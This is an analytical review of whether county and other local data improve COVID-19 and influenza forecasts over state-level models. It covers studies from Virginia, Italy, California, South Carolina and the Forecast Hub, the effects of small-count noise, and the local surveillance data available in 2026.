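Local fitting reduced the error by 39% to 52%. But the state version was already partly local, because both runs used a reproduction number estimated from each place's own cases. The experiment therefore shows only whether the other settings should be local too, not how well Virginia's trend would have predicted Richmond's.

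The incubation period of the virus shouldn't differ between Richmond and Norfolk, so the local settings probably compensated for something else in the model. Unreported infections are an exception, since access to tests could well have differed between places.

All six forecasts were too low, as were the model's four-week forecasts for each of the 20 most populous states. Cases were accelerating that month, so any adjustment that happened to raise the forecasts would have made them more accurate. The test covered three of Virginia's 133 counties and cities, all in the same four weeks, which is too few to rule this out as the reason for any improvement.

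### Adding up local forecasts

In the second test, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that adding up county or cluster forecasts predicted a state's daily cases better than modeling the state directly, at every horizon from one to four weeks. They say in one place that the smaller units lowered the error by 30%, and in another that the state model's error was 30% higher, which would mean the smaller units lowered it by only 23%. For cumulative deaths, the county, cluster and state models did about equally well for two weeks, and the state model then fell slightly behind.

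Clusters did as well as single counties, or slightly better. This suggests that the gain came from separating parts of a state with different outbreaks, and that county-level detail wasn't necessary.

Reporting breaks may also explain part of the gain. In California and Washington, the state forecasts became inaccurate after a large spike in reported cases, while the summed cluster forecasts did not. A spike in one cluster distorts only that cluster's forecast, but in a state model it may distort the forecast for the whole state. The results also seem to come from a single four-week period, so a few such spikes could have strongly affected the average.

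Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the COVID-19 epidemic*, found that in Italy, too, adding up forecasts for 21 regions predicted the national epidemic more accurately than fitting one model to the whole country. Both approaches used a compartment model to forecast one to four weeks ahead between October 2020 and January 2021. Coroneo and colleagues suggest the regional approach did better mainly because outbreaks and restrictions differed between regions, and because limits on travel made it less likely that the same unexpected change would affect all regions at once.

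Independent errors in county forecasts partly cancel when the forecasts are added together. If 25 equally large counties each have a typical forecast error of 20%, and the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 20% / √25, or 4%. But if every forecast is 20% too low because it misses the start of the same wave, the total is also 20% too low.

Adding up regional forecasts isn't always more accurate than forecasting the total directly, however. A separate model for each region can fit local differences, but it has less data, so its estimates are noisier. A single model for the total is steadier but may fit none of the regions. Coroneo and colleagues note that economists have usually found adding up to be more accurate, but that some studies of inflation found the opposite. Those studies possibly did so because they had only a few years of data, and forecasters in the spring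 of 2020 had only a few weeks.

### A neural network trained on county series

Song and colleagues trained a recurrent network on county data, using grouping to compensate for the shortage of local data. The network processes each county's recent cases both forward and backward and predicts the next 15 days. They retrained it repeatedly on the latest 75 days, a window length they chose using only data from before the test.

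Song and colleagues first train the network on all counties together. They then divide the counties into eight groups, each made up of counties with similar patterns of cases and deaths, and train a separate copy of the network further on each group. Counties in the same group can be far apart, so the method uses other counties as examples and doesn't depend on spread between neighbors.

They tested the network on forecasts from October 2020 to April 2022. Its rivals included standard autoregressions, simpler neural networks and a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error was than for persistence:

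| | 1 day | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with county groups | 90% | 83% | 45% |
| Similar network without groups | 85% | 75% | 44% |

Grouping reduced the error by about a third at one and seven days compared with the ungrouped network, but by only about 2% at 14 days. Grouping apparently helps only when the network also has the shared first stage, because a version that had groups but seems to have lacked that stage did worse than the ungrouped network.

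The reductions in error at one and seven days are suspiciously large. Song and colleagues replaced each day's cases with the average of that day and the six before it. If they also scored the forecasts against these averages, six of the seven daily counts in tomorrow's average were already known. Repeating today's average should then be a good forecast, and it is hard to see how a network could remove 90% of its error. Perhaps the persistence forecast used the unsmoothed counts, which jump from day to day.

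The smoothing also complicates the comparison with the Forecast Hub's ensemble. Song and colleagues summed their daily forecasts into weekly ones and report county errors less than half as large as the ensemble's. But each daily forecast is a seven-day average. The average for the first day of the coming week includes six past days, the next includes five, and so on down to none, so 21 of the 49 daily counts, or 43%, come from past days. The ensemble had to predict a week entirely in the future from the data available at the time, whereas Song and colleagues used counts that health departments could since have corrected.

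The state results provide another version of the second test by comparing the network's county forecasts, summed by state, with rival models trained directly on state data. At seven days, the summed forecasts had an error of 1,150 cases, compared with 1,198 for the ungrouped network trained on states. At 14 days, the errors were 1,935 and 1,940. Even with groups and far more data, the county network was only 4% better at seven days and practically no better at 14.

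Song and colleagues say that the network can accurately predict sudden changes, such as new outbreaks and peaks. They tested this on periods when cases kept growing from week to week. The network's error was at least 43% lower than persistence's one week ahead and at least 57% lower two weeks ahead. But persistence always predicts too few cases while an outbreak grows, so even a model that always predicted growth would beat it. A fairer test would also count how often the network predicted outbreaks that did not happen.

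The preprint's state-level errors often rose just before outbreaks. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network may predict outbreaks early, but the simpler interpretation is that its forecasts were wrong at those times. Early predictions would produce such errors only if the network forecast the rise too soon, and the size of an error alone can't show whether it did.

### Influenza in 173 Health Service Areas

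In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful version of the first test, although for influenza. They forecast the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza in 173 Health Service Areas, which are government-defined healthcare catchments that often cover several counties. The areas are in 31 states, and each has more than 250,000 residents.

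A single model, which combines many small decision trees to predict a range of outcomes, was trained on all the areas and states together. It forecast each area twice, once from the area's own recent data and once from its state's, and both forecasts were compared with what happened in the area. Because the model was the same, the comparison shows fairly directly what the local data added. Using percentages avoids having to divide a state's cases among its areas.

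The forecasts covered October to March in three seasons, from 2022–23 to 2024–25, at horizons of one to four weeks. For each season, the model was trained on the other two seasons and on the current season's data so far. The training data could therefore include later seasons, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but this applied to both the local and the state forecasts.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
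|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas where the local forecast had the lower WIS | 98.8% | 90.8% | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Average reduction in WIS | 39.2% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Areas where the local forecast had the lower absolute error | 96.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Average reduction in absolute error | 29.0% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, local forecasts | 90.5% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 72.0% |
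| Coverage of 95% intervals, state forecasts | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% | 58.0% |

Local data clearly improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead. At four weeks, the local forecast had the lower absolute error in only 92 of the 173 areas, close to the 86 or 87 expected by chance. It still had the better WIS in 120 areas, probably because the WIS also scores the intervals. A state's percentage moves more smoothly than a single area's, so intervals suited to the state are too narrow for the area. Much of the benefit of local data at longer horizons therefore came from more realistic intervals, with little improvement in the central forecast.

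The change in WIS also varied widely around the averages. For the middle 95% of areas, the reduction at one week ranged from about 6% to 77%, while the change at four weeks ranged from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

### Where local data helped most

Local data helped most in areas with a small share of their state's population, especially highly urban ones, and in states with many metropolitan areas. Population share matters partly because a small area contributes little to the state figure. Suppose influenza accounts for 8% of emergency visits in an area and 4% in the rest of the state. If the area has 60% of the state's visits, the state figure is 6.4%, which is 1.6 points below the area's. If it has 5%, the state figure is 4.2%, which is 3.8 points below. Kim and colleagues expect the largest gains in states such as California and Texas and in parts of the Southeast.

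Differences in timing matter too. On average, local peaks came at about the same time as the state's, but some came more than five weeks earlier or later. In 2023–24, influenza peaked around Des Moines, Iowa, nine weeks before it peaked statewide. The local peak was 13% lower than the state's, so the season may have had two peaks of similar height, with the first slightly higher in Des Moines and the second slightly higher statewide. In that case, the nine-week gap would exaggerate the difference between the two epidemics. Local peaks also differed from the state's in height, by a factor of up to 2.8 in either direction.

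### Local level or local trend

Much of the gain in the influenza study may come from knowing an area's current level rather than from predicting its trend. Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage for local data with a baseline that always forecasts no change. Local data can improve those forecasts only by setting the right starting level and suitable prediction intervals. A gain that comes from knowing the current level would also shrink at longer horizons, as the study's gain does, because that level matters less four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

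A health officer can adjust a state forecast for the local level of influenza without a local model. If influenza accounts for 6% of visits locally and 4% in the state, and the state forecast for next week is 5%, the officer can apply the state's predicted 25% growth to the local figure and predict 7.5%. If the outcome is 7.2%, the adjusted forecast is off by 0.3 percentage points and the unadjusted one by 2.2. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that officials may adjust state forecasts in this way, but they didn't test it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues didn't either, so both studies compare county or local models with a weak alternative.

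It is uncertain how far the influenza results apply to COVID-19 in 2020. Outbreaks differed more between places in the first months of the pandemic, which would have made local data more valuable. But forecasters had no earlier seasons to learn from, and the case counts they had to predict depended on testing. The publicly available influenza data also cover areas with only 43% of the US population, and the study leaves out small areas because their figures were too noisy.

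*Flu MetroCast*, an epiENGAGE project, now collects weekly influenza forecasts for US metropolitan areas. It is led by the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where several members of the Kim et al. team work. Forecasts made in advance would allow a stricter test of local data, particularly if someone also scored state forecasts adjusted to each area's latest level. Until then, the case for local data is strong for forecasts one or two weeks ahead in populous areas, but a state forecast and one recent local number may provide much of the benefit.

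## When is a county too small, or the wrong unit?

The influenza study that favored local data tested only areas with more than 250,000 residents, and most US counties are far smaller. In a small county, chance alone can double or halve the number of cases from one week to the next, and no model can predict these swings.

### How much small counts vary by chance

If infections happen independently of each other, a county's weekly cases follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. A county with 4 expected cases has a standard deviation of 2, or 50% of the expected number, while a county with 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. Even if a forecaster knew that the expected number in the first county was exactly 4, the county would still have 8 or more cases in about one week in 20.

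This noise also hides trends. If expected cases grow by 25%, from 4 to 5, the recorded count will still fall about 30% of the time. With the same growth from 400 to 500, it will fall less than 0.1% of the time.

Real counts vary more than this because infections aren't independent. If cases always came in households of four, and only the number of households followed a Poisson distribution, the noise would double, to 100% in the small county and 10% in the large one. Slow reporting adds errors that don't shrink as counties get larger. A laboratory that holds back a fifth of its results for a week lowers both counts by 20%.

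Noise limits how much any model can improve on a simple baseline. The table below gives typical errors (root mean squared errors) in cases, assuming that expected cases rise by half every week and the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| Forecast for next week | Small county (expected cases rise from 4 to 6) | Large county (400 to 600) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact expected number | 2.4 | 24 |
| Last week's count | 3.7 | 202 |
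| Last week's count plus the latest weekly change | 5.0 | 83 |

Following the trend cuts the baseline's error by more than half in the large county, but makes the forecast worse in the small county because most of the latest change there was chance. Even a perfect model reduces the baseline's error by only about a third in the small county, compared with 88% in the large one.

### The Forecast Hub's county record

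Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) published the fullest evaluation of county forecasts, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They scored 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, that teams submitted to the Forecast Hub between July 28, 2020, and December 21, 2021. Of these, 9.4 million (97%) were for counties, although the abstract describes them all as state-level forecasts. Fifteen models, including the Hub's own, covered enough counties and weeks to qualify for the county analysis.

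Lopez and colleagues mainly measured each model's weighted interval score (WIS) relative to the Hub's baseline, adjusted for forecasts its team skipped. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, while 11 did so for the nation. They sorted the counties by population into five groups of equal size. Most models did worse relative to the baseline in smaller counties, but three did better and one showed no clear pattern.

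The Hub's ensemble beat the baseline by about the same margin at every scale. It used the median of all submitted forecasts, which probably removed the most extreme reactions to noise. A growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline for the nation and the states but did worse than the baseline in smaller counties, as one might expect of a model that follows trends.

An ensemble called LNQ-ens1 did better than the Hub's ensemble on most measures. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so it made no forecasts for the Delta or Omicron waves. The team also chose the weights of its component models by hand each week, which makes it hard to tell why the forecasts were good.

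The intervals missed too many outcomes in large places as well as small ones. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again while Delta and Omicron cases were growing. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because coverage had been low in repeated surges. In the last set it posted, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon.

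Small counts can't explain these failures, because states were recording thousands of cases a week. The models mostly missed how fast cases were rising. They predicted a clear increase most often for weeks when cases turned out to be peaking, so many of their warnings came late. Reporting breaks don't seem to have been the main cause either, at least for states, since leaving out weeks with revised or abnormal counts hardly changed the results.

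### When a county's own data are worth using

The weaker performance of forecasts for small counties does not contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that local data usually predict a local target better than state data do, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lopez and colleagues compared county forecasts with a county baseline and state forecasts with a state baseline. Kim and colleagues' influenza study kept the target the same and changed only the data.

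Suppose a state model's forecast of state cases is off by 10%, and a county model's forecast of county cases is off by 30%. If the county's health officer applies the state's trend to the county, that forecast is off by 50%. The state forecast is the most accurate of the three, but the officer needs a forecast of county cases, and the county model gives the better one. Lopez and colleagues similarly note that other forecasting systems have had more skill at smaller scales, probably because local transmission predicts local cases better than the aggregate does.

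Local data can still be too noisy to use alone. Suppose that estimating a county's cases by multiplying the state's case rate by the county's population is typically off by 30%. The county's own count of n cases has relative Poisson noise of 1/√n, so it is the better guide if n is above 1/0.3², or about 11. If cases come in households of four, the noise doubles and the threshold rises to about 44.

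Whether a county is large enough to forecast therefore depends on its current case rate and can change within months. At 100 weekly cases per 100,000 residents, a county needs 44,000 residents to reach 44 cases. At ten per 100,000, it needs 440,000.

A forecaster can combine the two sources. If their errors are independent and the county's own count has Poisson noise, the best weight for that count in a county with n cases is 0.3² / (0.3² + 1/n). The weight is 26% for a county with 4 cases and 97% for one with 400. Averaging several weeks would also reduce the noise, but the average would react more slowly when cases start to rise.

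### Virginia, South Carolina and California

Few studies have run the same methods at several scales. In *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, Lynch and Gore (2021) tested seven simple methods on cumulative cases in Virginia from March 7 to April 22, 2020. They made more than 200,000 one-, three- and seven-day-ahead forecasts for counties, health districts (which can cover several counties) and the state.

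A moving average of the previous three days had the lowest error at all three scales. Its median error for the next day was 0.67 cases for counties, 3.07 for health districts and 17.43 for the state, differences that mainly reflect the size of the places. Percentage errors did not fall steadily as places got larger. Most methods had their highest percentage errors for health districts, which are between counties and the state in size, while repeating the previous day's total had its lowest for counties.

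That last result probably comes from counties with no new cases. If a county has three cases in total and no one tests positive the next day, repeating the previous day's total gives exactly the right forecast. The success of the moving average is harder to explain. While cases are rising, the average of the last three cumulative totals is below the latest total, so repeating the latest total should always be more accurate. Relying on this ranking of methods would be unwise.

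South Carolina fits the expected pattern better. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) forecast daily cases for the state and for its five counties with the most cases in *Spatial-Temporal Relationship Between Population Mobility and COVID-19 Outbreaks in South Carolina*. Their model used past cases and the number of Twitter users who moved more than half a mile in a day. The table shows their reported accuracy, which is 100% minus the percentage error.

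| | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 98.7% | 90.9% | 81.6% |
| Charleston | 85.1% | 76.7% | 72.1% |
| Greenville | 93.3% | 85.2% | 74.5% |
| Horry | 69.0% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Spartanburg | 76.0% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| Richland | 72.2% | 76.8% | 73.6% |

The state forecast was more accurate than every county forecast at every horizon, but chance variation in small counts explains little of the gap. Spartanburg's 14-day forecast missed by 452 cases, or about 40%, which implies a total of roughly 1,140 cases. Poisson noise in a count that size is only 3%.

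Part of the gap may come from county errors that canceled out in the state total. Each county also had less Twitter data, with fewer than 200 moving users a day for most of the study, compared with around 1,000 for the state. All the results come from one two-week period, October 29 to November 11, 2020, so the counties could easily have ranked differently in another month.

White and colleagues evaluated forecasts of the number of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in 55 of California's 58 counties between February 2021 and February 2022. As a share of each county's hospital capacity, the errors in 14-day-ahead forecasts were typically larger and more variable in less populous counties.

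Noise must be part of the reason. An error of three patients is 12% of capacity in a county with 25 beds and 0.3% in one with 1,000. That error is still a problem for the small hospital, which may not have the staff for three unexpected patients.

Small counties also had fewer models to choose from. COVID NearTerm, which ranked first in head-to-head comparisons, made no forecasts for the rural north of the state. A simple growth model ranked fourth overall but came first in 12 counties. White and colleagues suggest that each county could favor the models that have worked best there. That seems sensible for a large county like San Diego, but in a small county a model can easily rank first by luck.

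### Which communities had worse forecasts

In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) asked whether errors also differed by race, ethnicity and urbanization. They studied 36 models' forecasts for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. They divided each error by the county's population, then used regressions to compare counties, adjusting for state, age, chronic illness, model type, forecast horizon and phase of the pandemic.

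Errors were higher in counties with a larger Hispanic share of the population, slightly lower where the Black share was larger, and much lower where the Asian share was larger, in each case relative to the White share. Abrar and colleagues also report that errors were 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan areas than in large ones, and 6.5% higher in counties with only small towns or rural areas.

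The sizes of these differences are less certain than their directions. Abrar and colleagues interpret the Hispanic result as 21.6% more error for every 1% increase in the Hispanic share. At that rate, a county with a Hispanic share 20 percentage points higher would have about 50 times the error (1.216^20), which is not credible. The regression probably used shares on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case, a county with only Hispanic residents would have 21.6% more error than a county with none, and a 20-point difference would add about 4%.

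The regression also predicted the square root of the error. Squaring roughly doubles small percentage differences, so the rural gap of 6.5% becomes about 13% in the error itself. That is still modest given how noisy rural counts are. But Abrar and colleagues removed the largest 1% of errors before the analysis, and many of those may have come from small counties.

Higher case rates could produce the Hispanic result even if the forecasts were equally accurate in percentage terms. If one county has 500 weekly cases per 100,000 residents and another has 250, a 10% miss is 50 cases per 100,000 in the first and 25 in the second. The regression doesn't adjust for each county's case rate, so it may partly show where more people caught the virus. Comparing each model with a baseline for the same county would have reduced this problem.

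The analysis also treats about 1.5 million errors as independent, although many models missed the same surge in the same county, so it overstates the precision of the differences it measures. The result for Asian residents is particularly fragile because they make up less than 1% of the population in about two-thirds of the counties. Abrar and colleagues left out American Indian and Alaska Native residents because most counties had so few, so the audit doesn't show how well the forecasts served counties with large Native populations.

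One possible cause is poorer access to testing in some Hispanic and rural communities, which would make recorded cases a less steady measure of infections. Another is that phone mobility data underrepresent older and Black people. But models that used mobility data had almost the same average error as those that didn't, so this bias probably explains little of the overall pattern.

If officials allocate supplies according to forecasts, these errors could harm communities that already have fewer resources, depending on the direction of the error. A forecast that is too low could leave a county short of supplies, while one that is too high could bring it more than it needs. The audit's error measure combines both kinds of error.

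### Boundaries and alternative units

Counties can also be too large. A forecast for Los Angeles County could stay level while cases rise in one part and fall in another. Officials can't tell from a county forecast, even a perfect one, which neighborhoods need a testing site.

A small county can be the wrong unit because its residents often work or receive hospital care elsewhere. California usually counts patients in the county where they are hospitalized, so seriously ill residents of a county without a major hospital appear in another county's figures. White and colleagues left out Alpine, Sierra and Sutter counties, which lacked forecasts, patient counts or both.

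The choice of boundaries can change the apparent trend even when the epidemic stays the same. Take four towns arranged in a square, with cases for last week and this week:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 → 20 | 40 → 20 |
| South | 10 → 20 | 40 → 20 |

Suppose cases in an area divided into two counties fall from 100 to 80. If the county line separates north from south, cases in both counties fall from 50 to 40. If it separates west from east, cases in the western county double from 20 to 40, while those in the eastern county halve from 80 to 40. Geographers call this dependence on where boundaries are drawn the modifiable areal unit problem. It affects studies of lags and policies as well as forecasts, so a result that holds for counties may not hold for other units.

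Forecasters have several alternatives to the county:

| Unit | Basis | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Service Area | where residents seek care | forecasts of hospital demand | no government sets policy for it |
| Commuting zone | where people live and work | forecasts of spread between counties | little health data available |
| Group of similar counties | shared characteristics | training a model | members can be far apart |

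Forecasting by Health Service Area avoids much of the problem of patients crossing county lines for hospital care, because most patients stay within the area. Combining counties also reduces noise. If nine counties each have an expected count of 4 cases, Poisson noise falls from 50% of the expected count for a single county to 17% for all nine combined. However, a Health Service Area total, like a state total, can combine outbreaks that differ in timing.

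Commuting zones are groups of counties that form a single labor market. They suit a model of infections better, because commuters can carry the virus to a county whose hospitals they would never use. They may also cross state lines and so combine places with different policies and rules for counting cases. Both kinds of area weaken the argument from local policy, because the health officers who issue orders usually answer to a single county or state.

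A group of similar counties supplies more data than a single county, while differences between groups remain visible. In *A machine learning and clustering-based approach for county-level COVID-19 analysis*, Nicholson, Beattie and colleagues (2022) collected data on 160 characteristics of 3,106 counties, including demographics, weather, mobility and hospital capacity. They used several prediction methods to find the characteristics most closely related to COVID-19 outcomes, then grouped counties that were similar on those characteristics.

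They argue that models otherwise learn mostly from big cities. By September 6, 2020, 12 counties had recorded over 20% of US cases. They also cite an April 10, 2020 forecast by Oklahoma's health department of 9,300 cases and 469 deaths by May 1. The state recorded 3,748 cases and 230 deaths. But that forecast covered a whole state, and it may have failed because of poor assumptions about transmission, which grouping counties wouldn't have fixed.

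Nicholson and colleagues didn't test whether their groups improve forecasts. Tests of county networks and cluster models in other studies suggest that grouping can help, at least at short horizons. But grouping makes sense mainly for fitting the model. No health officer is responsible for a group of similar counties scattered across ten states, so the forecaster still has to forecast each county separately.

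### Local data and forecasts in 2026

Forecasters could not now make county case forecasts for the whole country as they did in 2020, because the national counts are no longer updated. Johns Hopkins stopped updating its counts on March 10, 2023. According to CDC's *Weekly COVID-19 County Level Of Community Transmission As Originally Posted*, the agency stopped reporting total cases and deaths on May 11, when the federal public health emergency expired.

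The CDC also replaced its county COVID-19 Community Levels with a low, medium or high rating based on hospital admissions. It reports that the two ratings agreed more than 99% of the time between February 2022 and March 2023. The agreement is high partly because the old levels already relied heavily on hospital data. By January 2024, CDC's *United States COVID-19 Hospitalizations, Deaths, Emergency Department (ED) Visits, and Test Positivity* (2024) offered county and state maps of those four measures instead of cases.

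Data shown by county may describe a larger area. The CDC calculates its emergency-visit figures for Health Service Areas, as percentages of all visits at the hospitals that report to it. According to Delphi's *National Syndromic Surveillance Program Emergency Department Visits*, each county's value is that of the area it belongs to. Two counties in the same area therefore have identical curves. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that their outbreaks were perfectly synchronized, or that a bordering county's data never improve a forecast.

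Unlike case counts, these percentages don't depend on how many people take a test at home or at a clinic. But they can rise because fewer people come in with other problems, and they are still noisy in small areas. CDC's *NSSP Emergency Department Visit Trajectories by State and Sub State Regions* classifies each area's trend as increasing, decreasing or unchanged, except where the data are missing or too sparse.

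Wastewater is another local measure, but a sample covers the area that drains into a treatment plant, and that area seldom matches a county. Some city agencies combine wastewater with medical data. The Houston Health Department, for example, uses both wastewater and healthcare visits to report levels and trends for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus).

Federal data can stop without warning. The CDC paused releases of emergency-visit data during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. As of November 14, it had not updated its wastewater data since September 25, according to *Respiratory Virus Activity Levels* (2025). In 2020, forecasters could choose among several independent compilers, so losing one source was less serious.

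Most current forecasts cover states. The University of Minnesota's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026) describes the tools available on March 3, 2026. Among them, the CDC's FluSight forecasts hospital admissions for states and the nation. Only two of the guide's three forecasting dashboards, RespiLens and Flu MetroCast, include metropolitan areas. The CDC's separate forecasts of emergency department visits are also national and state-level. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) reports that their accuracy declined during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season, much as the COVID-19 case forecasts had failed during surges.

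Flu MetroCast is the main test of local forecasting. epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines* scheduled weekly submissions from November 19, 2025, to May 20, 2026, each forecasting the current week and the next three. The forecasts covered New York City as a whole, Health Service Areas in 11 states, and seven regions that together include all 100 North Carolina counties. Those regions range from seven counties in the southeast to 25 in the northeast, so even a local forecasting project combines most small counties with their neighbors.

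The organizers also collected state forecasts and planned to compare them with the local ones in a preregistered evaluation. They wanted to know where local forecasts help most, and whether that depends on population density, geographic size or the number of population centers.

Researchers still build county models where they can obtain the data. *A one health visual analytics approach for syndromic surveillance* (Basheer, Saidi and colleagues, 2026) modeled weekly county data on influenza and RSV in Arizona, COVID-19 cases and deaths in Arkansas, and COVID-19 hospitalizations in Oklahoma. The Oklahoma models combined wastewater and environmental data with records of illness in cats and dogs. Extra data improved most but not all versions of the models, and the value of the pet data depended on the species. These research case studies show what such data might add where they exist, but they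 don't show that other counties could get a reliable weekly forecast.
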